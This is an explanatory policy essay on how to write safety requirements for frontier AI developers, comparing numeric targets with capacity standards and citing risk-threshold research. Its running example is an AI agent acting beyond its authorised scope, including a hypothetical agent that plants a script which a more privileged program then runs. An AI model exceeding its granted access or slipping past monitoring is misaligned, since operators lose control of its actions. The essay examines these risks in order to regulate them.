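# Numerical Targets and Descriptive Capacity Standards in Safety Requirements for AI Developers

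## Two ways to write a safety requirement for an AI developer

A safety requirement for an AI developer is a binding rule about what a company that builds AI models must do, achieve or avoid so that its models do not cause serious harm. Most proposals concern frontier AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) uses that term for highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon or to evade human control.

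The writer of a safety requirement has to state how much safety is enough, and can do so in two main ways. A numerical target sets a number, and the developer passes or fails depending on how a measured quantity compares with it. A capacity standard describes in words what the developer must be able to do, and an assessor (the regulator, auditor or evaluator who decides whether a developer complies) judges the evidence.

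Take the case of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone by running code, changing files or sending messages. The person or company in charge gives the agent a scope: these files, that account, nothing on the outside network. Sometimes an agent goes beyond it. A regulator who wants developers to catch this could write either of two sentences:

- The developer's monitoring flags at least 99% of out-of-scope actions in drills.
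- The developer can detect, halt and investigate out-of-scope actions, as shown to an independent assessor.

A drill here is a staged test, in which testers make an agent attempt forbidden actions and count the alarms.

The two sentences differ in scope as well as in whether they set a number. The first covers only flagging, so a developer could comply with a monitor whose alarms nobody answers. The second covers three abilities but doesn't specify how good each must be. A drafter could close much of the gap in scope without changing form, for instance by adding to the first sentence that staff must stop the agent within 60 seconds in 95 out of 100 drills. Some objections to one form or the other are about what a particular draft left out.

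### The parts of a requirement

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 U.S. National Academies report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, starts from four elements: a command, a regulator who issues it and checks compliance, a regulated entity that must obey, and consequences if it does not. For AI, it helps to be more specific and ask who is bound, what the assessor judges, what level the requirement sets, what evidence counts, and what happens if the requirement is not met.

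The rule in the running example binds the developer, but it could just as well bind the company that deploys the agent, since that company usually writes the permissions.

An assessor could judge whether the agent stays in scope on its own (the model), whether the monitor detects when it strays (the safeguard), or whether someone with the authority to shut it down is on duty at any hour (the organisation). A figure of 99% means something different for each. It could be the share of tasks in which the agent stays in scope, or the share of lapses that the monitor catches.

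The first sentence states the required level explicitly, while the second leaves it implicit in the word "can". A developer that halts a runaway agent after six hours can, in some sense, halt it, and the assessor has to decide whether six hours is fast enough.

The two forms require more similar evidence than they appear to. The capacity standard needs tests too, and a sensible assessor would ask for drill results. The forms differ in how the assessor uses those results. A result of 98.9% fails the numerical target, but under the capacity standard the assessor weighs it alongside staffing records and the history of real incidents. Under either form, somebody has to decide who designs the drills and which version of the agent takes part, and as written, the numerical target specifies neither.

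Consequences can be weak even where the duty looks strict. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a Massachusetts law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less and have a state-authorised planner certify them. The firms did not have to follow their plans. A developer that misses its 99% target might likewise face anything from a halt in deployment to a written request for a plan.

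### Number or description, result or process

A safety requirement can use a number or a description, and it can specify a result or a process, which the National Academies call ends and means. All four combinations exist, but people often confuse the two distinctions because numbers feel like results and descriptions feel like paperwork. They then take "set a number" to mean "judge developers by outcomes".

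| | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Monitoring flags at least 99% of out-of-scope actions in drills. *Elsewhere:* a limit on sulphur dioxide emissions. | The developer can detect, halt and investigate out-of-scope actions, as shown to an independent assessor. *Elsewhere:* a workplace free from recognised hazards. |
| **Process** | The developer reports every out-of-scope incident to the regulator within 72 hours. *Elsewhere:* a compliance audit every three years. | The developer studies how its agents could leave their scope and revises its controls as it learns. *Elsewhere:* a safety management programme. |

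The three-year audit comes from the American chemical-safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. The other comparisons come from the National Academies. The 72-hour figure is invented.

The reporting deadline is exact, and an official can easily check whether a developer met it. But a developer whose agents break out a hundred times a week complies fully if it reports each breakout on time. The deadline is still useful because regulators learn from the reports, but its precision has no effect on how the agents behave.

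The usual terms add to the confusion. *Performance-Based Regulation (2003)* defines its title phrase in the ordinary way, as regulation that sets performance goals and lets firms decide how to meet them. But the National Academies found that regulatory professionals also use the phrase for rules that require firms to run risk analyses and management programmes, which are processes rather than performance goals. "Prescriptive" is no better, because an order to set up a management programme also prescribes something.

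It is debatable where a capacity standard belongs, because an ability is not quite an outcome. The National Academies class "demonstrate the capability to evacuate all occupants from a building in a designated time" as a result, and the running example also requires a capability, so it sits in the top row. The evacuation rule also shows that a capacity standard can include a number. The boundary between the rows is still blurry, because an assessor who wants to know whether a developer can investigate an incident will end up reading its procedures and interviewing its staff.

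The National Academies also distinguish rules aimed at a single cause of a problem from rules aimed at the problem itself. American car-safety rules are mostly of the first kind, with separate standards for lights, stability and brakes. The fuel-economy rules are of the second kind and set an average for a maker's whole fleet. Both versions of the running example address a single cause, as the brake standard does. A developer could satisfy either one and its agent could still do great harm within its authorised scope, at the request of a malicious user.

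### Numbers that do different jobs

Some of the best-known numbers in AI regulation are trigger thresholds, which determine whom or what a rule covers rather than how safe a model must be. For example, a rule might apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 computing operations. Exceeding the threshold gives a model's developer duties that others don't have, but it is not a violation. A model just below the threshold is not necessarily safe.

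Older safety law also uses numbers to determine when its duties apply. American chemical-safety rules, in Coglianese and Lazer's account, apply to firms that use more than a specified quantity of a listed substance. Firms may lawfully exceed that quantity, but those that do must analyse hazards and write operating procedures. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) likewise separate the problem of when AI regulation should apply from the problem of what it should then require. A statute can therefore use a figure such as 10^26 to determine when it applies and still state all its safety duties in words.

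Computing power is a popular trigger because it is easy to measure and has so far risen with models' abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls it an initial filter at best. It can miss a dangerous model built with less computation through better algorithms, or flag a large model that is harmless. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial filter in 2023 with much the same reservation.

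A capability threshold follows the danger more closely. It is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards, such as a model's being able to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. It too is a trigger, since it sets when stronger safeguards are required but not how well they must work. Capability thresholds can be numerical or descriptive. The evaluation group METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, meaning their published policies on severe risks from their models. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft said it chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while methods of assessing these risks are still young.

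When a number does set a requirement, what it measures matters a good deal. A risk target limits the likelihood of a harm of a given size, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. A test performance target, like the 99%, measures how a model or safeguard performs under set conditions. A resource target fixes an input, such as spending 5% of the training budget on security audits. An accountant can verify that a developer met a resource target, but this guarantees only that the developer spent the money.

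A little arithmetic shows how far a test score can sit from a risk. Suppose agents carry out N tasks a year and stray out of scope in a fraction p of them. The monitor flags a fraction d of those lapses in time to stop any damage, and a fraction h of the lapses it misses lead to serious harm. Then

expected serious harms per year = N × p × (1 − d) × h.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents do ten million tasks a year, with one lapse per thousand tasks, d at 99% and one serious harm per ten thousand missed lapses. The expected number of serious harms is then 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the agents do ten times as many tasks, and have enough extra access to make each missed lapse ten times as likely to cause serious harm, the expected number rises to one a year. The monitor has not changed, and the developer still meets its target. The calculation also makes the large assumption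 that the monitor does as well in real use as in drills.

A regulator concerned with risk itself has reason to want a number for it, but that number is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society, but considers them hard to apply for now because AI lacks aviation's long record of data and well-understood ways of failing.

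### What legal and regulatory theory adds

Lawyers have argued for decades over a similar choice between "rules", such as a speed limit, and "standards", such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as a matter of cost and timing. Whoever writes a rule decides its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules typically cost more to write, but standards tend to cost more to use, both for people working out what they may do and for the adjudicator.

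Put as a formula, with F for the cost of writing and c for the cost of each application, a rule is cheaper over n applications when

n × (c_standard − c_rule) > F_rule − F_standard.

Frequent use favours a rule over a standard, and although there are few frontier AI developers, each makes many decisions about releases and permissions to which the requirement would apply. However, a numerical target has to be rewritten each time advances in the technology make it outdated. If that happens every year, there is little time for the target's use to justify the work of writing it.

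*From Principles to Rules (2024)*, a handbook chapter on frontier AI, recommends relying mainly on high-level principles for now, with some requirements written as specific rules from the start. It says rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can go out of date and encourage a box-ticking attitude. The recommendation depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, and on an urgent effort to build up regulators' expertise. Without these, developers would decide for themselves what a principle requires. The chapter also acknowledges that readers who reject its assumptions might prefer more rules.

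Kaplow's second argument for rules is that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. For example, an engineer can build towards a 99% target more easily than towards an assessor's future opinion.

The distinction between numerical targets and capacity standards does not exactly match the one between rules and standards. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a law is from when its details are decided. The 99% target looks like a rule, but if the assessor invents the drills after the developer has built its monitor, much of the requirement's content is decided late. A regulator could also bring a capacity standard close to a rule by publishing ten pages of guidance, with worked cases, on what "detect, halt and investigate" means. The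 argument from cost supports a numerical target only to the extent that the regulator has settled the test and the meaning of "out of scope" in advance, along with the figure.

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work that it governs. Technology-based regulation governs the acting stage and specifies equipment or steps, such as an isolated computing environment of a given design for every agent. Performance-based regulation governs the output stage, setting the result and leaving the method to the firm. Management-based regulation governs the planning stage and requires the firm to plan for, control and review its own risks. Under American food-safety rules, for example, a meat processor must find the points in production where it can control a hazard and set a limit for each. Such a system contains many numbers, but the firm sets them, not the regulator.

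They consider a technology rule workable if firms resemble each other and use stable technology, and a performance rule workable if the regulator can measure outputs accurately at low cost. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based regulation, other things being equal, provided the regulator can get firms to take the public's goals seriously in their plans and then carry the plans out.

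Coglianese and Crum put AI in that last group. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too fast for fixed designs, and that the outputs of concern are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow uses such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake.

It is not obvious whether catching out-of-scope actions is more like testing a brake or supervising a general-purpose model. It looks like testing a brake when the scope is a written list of permissions and the system logs every action, and the 99% target suits that case. The resemblance is much weaker when the scope depends on what the user meant and the agent can find routes that no tester thought of. Many deployments probably contain some of each.

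A capacity standard does not follow directly from the scheme in either case. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, whereas a capacity standard requires it to be able to do something, and someone still has to assess whether it can. If outputs are hard to measure, stating the requirement in words leaves the assessor to solve that problem, with some freedom in how to do so.

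## The case for numerical targets

Supporters of numerical targets distrust the discretion a capacity standard gives the assessor. Suppose a developer plans to release an agent on Friday, and on Wednesday its monitor flags only 96% of out-of-scope actions in drills. Under the 99% target, the developer has failed and must improve the monitor or delay the release. Under the capacity standard, its staff can argue that 96% still counts as being able to detect such actions, or that the misses were minor and a fix will follow next month. They may be right, but they also have a release date to meet, and the assessor has to answer them under the same deadline.

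### Setting the standard before the pressure arrives

Much of the published case for numerical targets concerns risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood of a harm of a given size. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know how large it is, and that committing to a threshold beforehand makes this harder. They also think a threshold makes it more likely that somebody acts on a risk estimate, since without one a company can commission an estimate and continue without changing its plans.

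*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers decide how much risk to tolerate, and derive their targets from it, before the final training run begins. It comes from SaferAI, a research group that adapts risk management from older industries to AI. As the model neared completion, developers would mainly have to measure it and look for unforeseen dangers. One reason for deciding early is that some protections, such as securing a model against theft, take a long time to build. Another is that staff would set the standard before they have a release deadline to meet.

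A numerical target shifts some commercial pressure from setting the threshold to measuring the risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that the estimates are uncertain enough to make this possible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies divide the work among separate groups of assessors. For a biological attack, one group could estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps with release. Assessors who see only one step have a harder time manipulating the total estimate.

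A numerical target also lets developers choose their own methods, which is useful when this year's best safeguard may look poor next year. But that freedom makes the regulator's job harder. Koessler and colleagues expect that checking compliance with a risk threshold would take a lot of effort and expertise, and that regulators might have to make their own risk estimates.

### Comparing developers and exposing the risk they accept

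Numbers can reveal differences that a verbal finding would hide. Suppose an evaluator gives two agents the same tasks in a simulated network and counts how often each attacks a system outside its authorised scope without being asked to. In this invented example, one agent does so in 30% of runs and the other in 6%.

An assessor who wrote only that both agents sometimes attack targets outside their scope would be correct but leave out a fivefold difference in how often they do it. The comparison is informative even without a pass mark. It is weaker support for a binding numerical target, for two reasons. The rates describe how two agents behave in a simulation and don't measure how well a developer would detect and halt them. And although a limit of 10% would pass one agent and fail the other, a regulator could not determine from the rates alone whether to choose 10%, 1% or 0.01%.

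Numerical risk estimates also let a company compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company can express cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths or economic damage, and see whether it tolerates far more of one than the other. If it sets its capability thresholds without such estimates, it could tolerate far more of one risk without knowing it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates provide this benefit even without a limit.

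Any developer that releases a powerful model accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. Campos and colleagues argue that developers currently set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their choice of safeguards, so most outsiders cannot tell what it is. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to state it themselves and explain any large departure from the risk levels other industries accept.

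*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a sharper demand. Its views are those of its authors, not of the whole institute. The essay reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and finds that none provided for assigning probabilities to anything. It argues that sound engineering requires developers to put a number on their uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess".

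Collman and colleagues use persuasion as an example. Anthropic's framework acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left them out of its commitments, because the company did not think anyone understood the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a developer could justify leaving persuasion out with a well-supported claim that its risk of catastrophe is below some percentage, but not by saying that the risk is poorly understood. They want developers to include even dangers that nobody has thought of yet in the total risk. They expect that an honest total would be too high to defend, and they think this is why companies avoid publishing one.

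Critics would certainly attack any number a company published, but Collman and colleagues reply that inviting this criticism is largely the purpose of publishing one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make a calmer version of the argument in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. A developer's prediction that its model will "significantly" increase cybercrime losses is consistent with almost any outcome. If the developer instead predicts a tenfold increase and losses barely move, reviewers can see that the prediction was wrong and look for the faulty step.

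These are good arguments for making developers publish risk estimates. They support a numerical target less directly, because a regulator could require disclosure without setting a limit on the risk. The case for a limit rests more on the earlier argument about pressure and on the experience of industries that already have one.

### What the aviation and nuclear numbers govern

The best-known limit comes from the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur less than once per billion flight-hours (10^-9 per hour). Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming the aircraft never stops flying. The limit applies only to failures of the aircraft, so it excludes crashes caused by pilots' mistakes. No manufacturer can test a new design for a billion flight-hours,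 so engineers have to estimate its failure rate from what they know about its parts.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its safety goals to judge whether it needs new general requirements for nuclear plants, according to Koessler and colleagues. Its 1986 policy statement said that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already face from other accidents. This number guides the regulator as it writes rules, and plant operators mostly deal with the rules. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, regulators in many industries require firms to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

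All these figures depend on what they include. American rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit is more than three times each old one. An AI rule that capped "the risk of catastrophe" would likewise need to specify which catastrophes count, over what period, and whether to count all of the risk or only the part that AI adds.

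Regulators have also not agreed on how safe is safe enough. Many have settled on one in a million a year as the limit on an individual's risk of death, often by copying each other. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits that differ by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. This range weakens any claim that older industries have found the right number for AI. Still, numerical limits make the disagreement measurable, which rules that merely called for "adequate" safety would not.

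People disagree about how well the analogy applies to AI. Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed it with AI developers and officials at the 2025 AI Action Summit in France. In the OECD's account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants said that frontier AI changes constantly, has little history of incidents and has too many uses for anyone to estimate its risks easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

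The youth of AI is not a decisive objection to numerical targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large-scale estimate of reactor risk in 1975, long before the industry had decades of accident data. Its analysts broke a disaster into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each. The lack of a reasonably complete list of possible AI failures is a serious objection, however. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the nuclear method works when engineers can list in advance the main ways a system might fail. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they argue that frontier AI does not meet this condition, because it operates in open-ended settings and its errors can be hard to spot. They also see no consensus yet on the state of the art in AI risk modelling.

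The AI industry may have caused some of the gap itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI developers' emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

### Deriving a target from a tolerated risk

A regulator can set a numerical target for a safeguard by picking a number that sounds strict, such as 99%, or by deriving one from the harm it is willing to tolerate. Campos and colleagues describe the second approach, which uses two indicators. A key risk indicator measures whether a risk has risen enough to call for action, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures whether a safeguard works well enough, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach its own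 threshold too.

Take criminals who want a model's help to damage critical infrastructure. The figures here are invented.

The regulator first chooses how much risk to tolerate, say 0.001 harmful events a year, or one every thousand years. Analysts then trace the steps from the model to the harm. They expect 50 serious attempts a year and judge that an attempt with the model's full help has a 1% chance of success.

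That 1% depends on how capable the model is, so the developer needs a way to tell when a model has reached that level. This is the job of the key risk indicator. Experts might agree, for example, that a model gives this much help once it solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems. (Campos and colleagues use the same score in a fictional example of their own, and admit that such links remain hard to establish.)

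If the model had no safeguards, the expected number of harmful events would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. The safeguards have to bring this down to 0.001. If they fail in a fraction f of attempts, and an attempt that they stop does no harm, then

50 × f × 0.01 ≤ 0.001, so f ≤ 0.002.

Under the threshold for the key control indicator, the safeguards may fail in at most 0.2% of attempts. A regulator could write this threshold into a requirement as a numerical target.

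Any two of the three quantities determine the third, given the number of attempts. Suppose the developer's best safeguards fail in 2% of attempts. The regulator can't keep its tolerance of 0.001 and allow a model that gives attackers a 1% chance of success, but it could allow a weaker model that gives them a 0.1% chance. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because they have few effective safeguards against the worst risks and can more easily limit a model's abilities. If a developer can't reach the required level of control, they say, it must pause development until it can.

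The derivation is only as reliable as its inputs. The table gives the highest failure rate allowed for the safeguards when an input is ten times lower or higher than in the example.

| Input | Ten times lower | As in the example | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated harmful events a year (0.001) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Serious attempts a year (50) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Chance that an assisted attempt succeeds (1%) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
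| Attempts and chance of success together | 20% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

The tolerated rate is a choice, which may be unwise or unpopular, but the other two inputs are estimates and can be inaccurate. If analysts expect 50 attempts and there are 500, a developer whose safeguards fail in exactly 0.2% of attempts meets its target, but the expected harm is ten times what the regulator meant to tolerate. If both estimates are ten times too low, the expected harm is a hundred times too high. The last row of the table ranges from a safeguard that may fail once in five attempts, which a developer could probably build in a few hours, to one that may fail once in 50,000.

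Errors can also cancel out. If there are ten times as many attempts because less skilled people are making them, each may be much less likely to succeed, which would keep the answer near 0.2%. But the formula doesn't account for attackers who learn. Someone who finds a reliable way around a safeguard can reuse it and tell others, which makes the failure rate in last month's test a poor predictor of next month's.

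The same method can provide a basis for the 99% target in the running example, which so far has had none. With the invented figures from the previous section, an unmonitored fleet of agents would cause one serious harm a year, and a monitor that catches 99% of lapses in time would reduce that to 0.01. If the regulator tolerates only 0.001, the monitor has to catch 99.9%. Without this calculation, a regulator that chose 99% because it sounded demanding would unknowingly allow ten times the harm it meant to allow.

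*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly argues that a developer's own policy should back each pair of indicators with risk modelling that explains why meeting the control threshold keeps the remaining risk within the developer's risk tolerance.

### Where the estimates come from

Researchers have begun to produce the kind of estimates such a derivation needs. In Murray and colleagues' method, analysts choose scenarios and break each into factors they can estimate. They first estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI, then pick measurable indicators of what a model can do. Experts judge how each factor would change as the indicators rise, and a simulation combines their answers.

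Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the financial damage if it does. These inputs are more detailed than those in the worked example, which leaves out financial damage. Their key risk indicators were results on the hacking benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. For instance, an expert had to judge how likely an attack was to succeed if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones.

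The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed the answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

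In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The increase came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

Agreement between the estimators may matter more for a numerical target. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. In the table above, an error of that size moves the permitted failure rate from 0.2% to 0.02%.

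The human experts also disagreed widely on the quantities, especially for harder benchmark tasks, which are the most informative about future models. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. This is a sensible use for rough estimates, and much less demanding than using them to decide whether a company may release a model.

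Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, say in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that thresholds should be quantitative, while allowing for uncertainty, so that people know when they are getting close to one. That is hard to know with verbal thresholds. Several of the companies they compare promise to act when a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "material" help, and it's hard to say when a model is halfway there. The AI company Magic used a more specific threshold. One of its signs of critical danger was a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. A company could track how close a model is to that threshold as the cost falls to a half and then to a fifth.

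The Berkeley group proposes estimating cyber risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. For example, if a new test showed that a model writes more convincing phishing messages, analysts would revise the relevant probability, and the estimates that depend on it would change too. The group uses phishing as a case study but does not propose a definitive threshold.

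Another kind of target doesn't depend on risk estimates. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A regulator could enforce this without knowing how many attackers there are or how often they succeed, and could do so before a dangerous model existed. But the regulator would have to decide which research counts. For instance, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. And since the figure isn't derived from a tolerated level of risk, nobody can say how much safer people would be if developers and funders spent a third rather than a quarter.

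### How firmly a number should bind

Experts favour numbers, though less strongly than one might expect. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and 166 responded to some or all of its 98 statements in September and October 2024. Most of those invited were members of an OECD network drawn from government, business, academia and civil society, and the rest were other AI researchers. Respondents rated each statement they answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

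The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges of numbers, scored 0.62, and 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, the highest share for any statement. The highest score, 1.56, went to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, so the experts evidently cared more about verification than about whether thresholds were numerical. It is doubtful that numbers make risk estimates easier to check, though supporters of numerical targets can argue that they do. Respondents also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

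Respondents outside the private sector leaned in favour (0.70) of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, as the worked example does, while those in the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never asked whether thresholds were the right tool, and so may have suggested to respondents that they were.

A strict rule barring developers from deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 0.00. Requiring the company to examine the system further before deployment had far more support, averaging 1.49.

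Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, although they make one of the fullest cases for risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, much as the American nuclear regulator uses its goals to help set requirements. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. On that advice, a developer whose estimate exceeded the tolerated 0.001 events a year might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to cancel the release.

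## The case for descriptive capacity standards

To measure how many out-of-scope actions a monitor flags, testers must first think of actions for an agent to attempt. Suppose they think of 500 and the monitor flags 497, which meets the developer's 99% target. A month later, an agent does something the testers didn't think of. It leaves a harmless-looking script in a shared folder, and another program with wider permissions runs the script overnight. The test score is a poor guide to what happens next, which depends on whether an engineer notices the odd log entry, whether she is allowed to shut the agent down at night without calling her manager, and whether anyone can later work out what the script did. Supporters of capacity standards want to require these abilities directly.

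### Hazards that nobody has listed

Offshore oil regulators have a similar problem. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) contrasts explosions and capsizings on offshore platforms with pipeline corrosion, which regulators understand well enough to require a specific remedy, a low-voltage current that protects the steel. The offshore accidents arise from many interacting conditions, which differ between platforms and change as companies drill in deeper water. An operator can reduce injuries in drilling and helicopter transport without much changing the risk of an explosion. Britain therefore requires operators to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an installation is safe enough, and the United States requires them to run a safety management system. Both countries also have specific rules for the dangers they understand.

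The frequent lapses in an agent's logs, such as opening the wrong folder, may likewise have little in common with the lapse that causes a disaster. A monitor tuned to the frequent lapses will do well in drills that resemble them but may miss the disastrous one.

Counting past failures doesn't solve this, because defenders never hear of some of them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about how to stop thieves from copying a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of never became public, so an estimate based on detected attacks would be too low. RAND advises companies that face serious attackers to assume the attacker has unexpected access or tools, and to have two independent layers of security.

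Another argument for capacity standards is that safety methods change quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that the first safety frameworks appeared in late 2023 and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each moved on to a second generation by June 2025. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a numerical target also leaves developers free to adopt new methods. However, the tests used to measure the target go out of date. Drills for an agent that edits files reveal little about an agent that gives orders to fifty others, so somebody has to rewrite them before a 99% target means anything again. Under a capacity standard, the assessor can change the drills without changing the rule. A regulator could allow this under a numerical target too, but then the assessor would largely decide how hard the target is.

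Developers also know their systems far better than a regulator does. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, make this argument about factories, whose managers know best how to change them. They note that firms in the same industry, facing the same rules and competition, can have very different environmental records depending on how managers run them. Robert Kagan and his collaborators studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and sorted their management into five styles, from "true believers", who look for improvements that no law requires, to "environmental laggards", who resist even the legal minimum. If management matters that much, it makes sense to regulate it. But laggards know their mills well too, and a developer of that kind can use its knowledge to satisfy the assessor with as little effort as possible.

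### Why the Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds

In June 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had safety frameworks. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which the Forum defends as a compromise. A dangerous capability is more directly tied to harm than the amount of computation used in training is, and a developer can measure it more easily than the probability of a disaster.

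The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons, besides the short record of past failures, why that probability is so hard to estimate. A frontier model has a vast number of uses, while a nuclear plant has one clear use. Aviation regulators guard mainly against accidental failures, but AI developers also have to expect deliberate misuse and plan for abilities that no model has yet. The Forum describes threats from autonomous behaviour, such as an agent acting against its operator's intentions, as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment.

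These reasons are practical, and the Forum does not treat them as permanent. It says risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly once reliable estimation methods exist, and it concedes that capability thresholds can miss how people use a system after release. Its members also benefit from the present arrangement, because loosely worded thresholds leave them a lot of discretion.

Since a capability threshold is only a trigger, the frameworks typically add a test of whether the safeguards are good enough for the company to deploy the model or continue training it. That test is a capacity standard, though often a very loose one. In June 2025 OpenAI's criterion was that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft's that they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon's that they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. Whether safeguards pass these tests depends mostly on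 how the adverb is read. Amazon at least gave the example of preventing malicious people from reliably getting the dangerous ability out of the model. An assessor can use that example because it identifies an opponent and what the opponent must fail to do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold that its members use in varying forms. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. The Forum admits that "significant" is ambiguous, that developers have to use their judgement, and that this may make it hard to compare companies.

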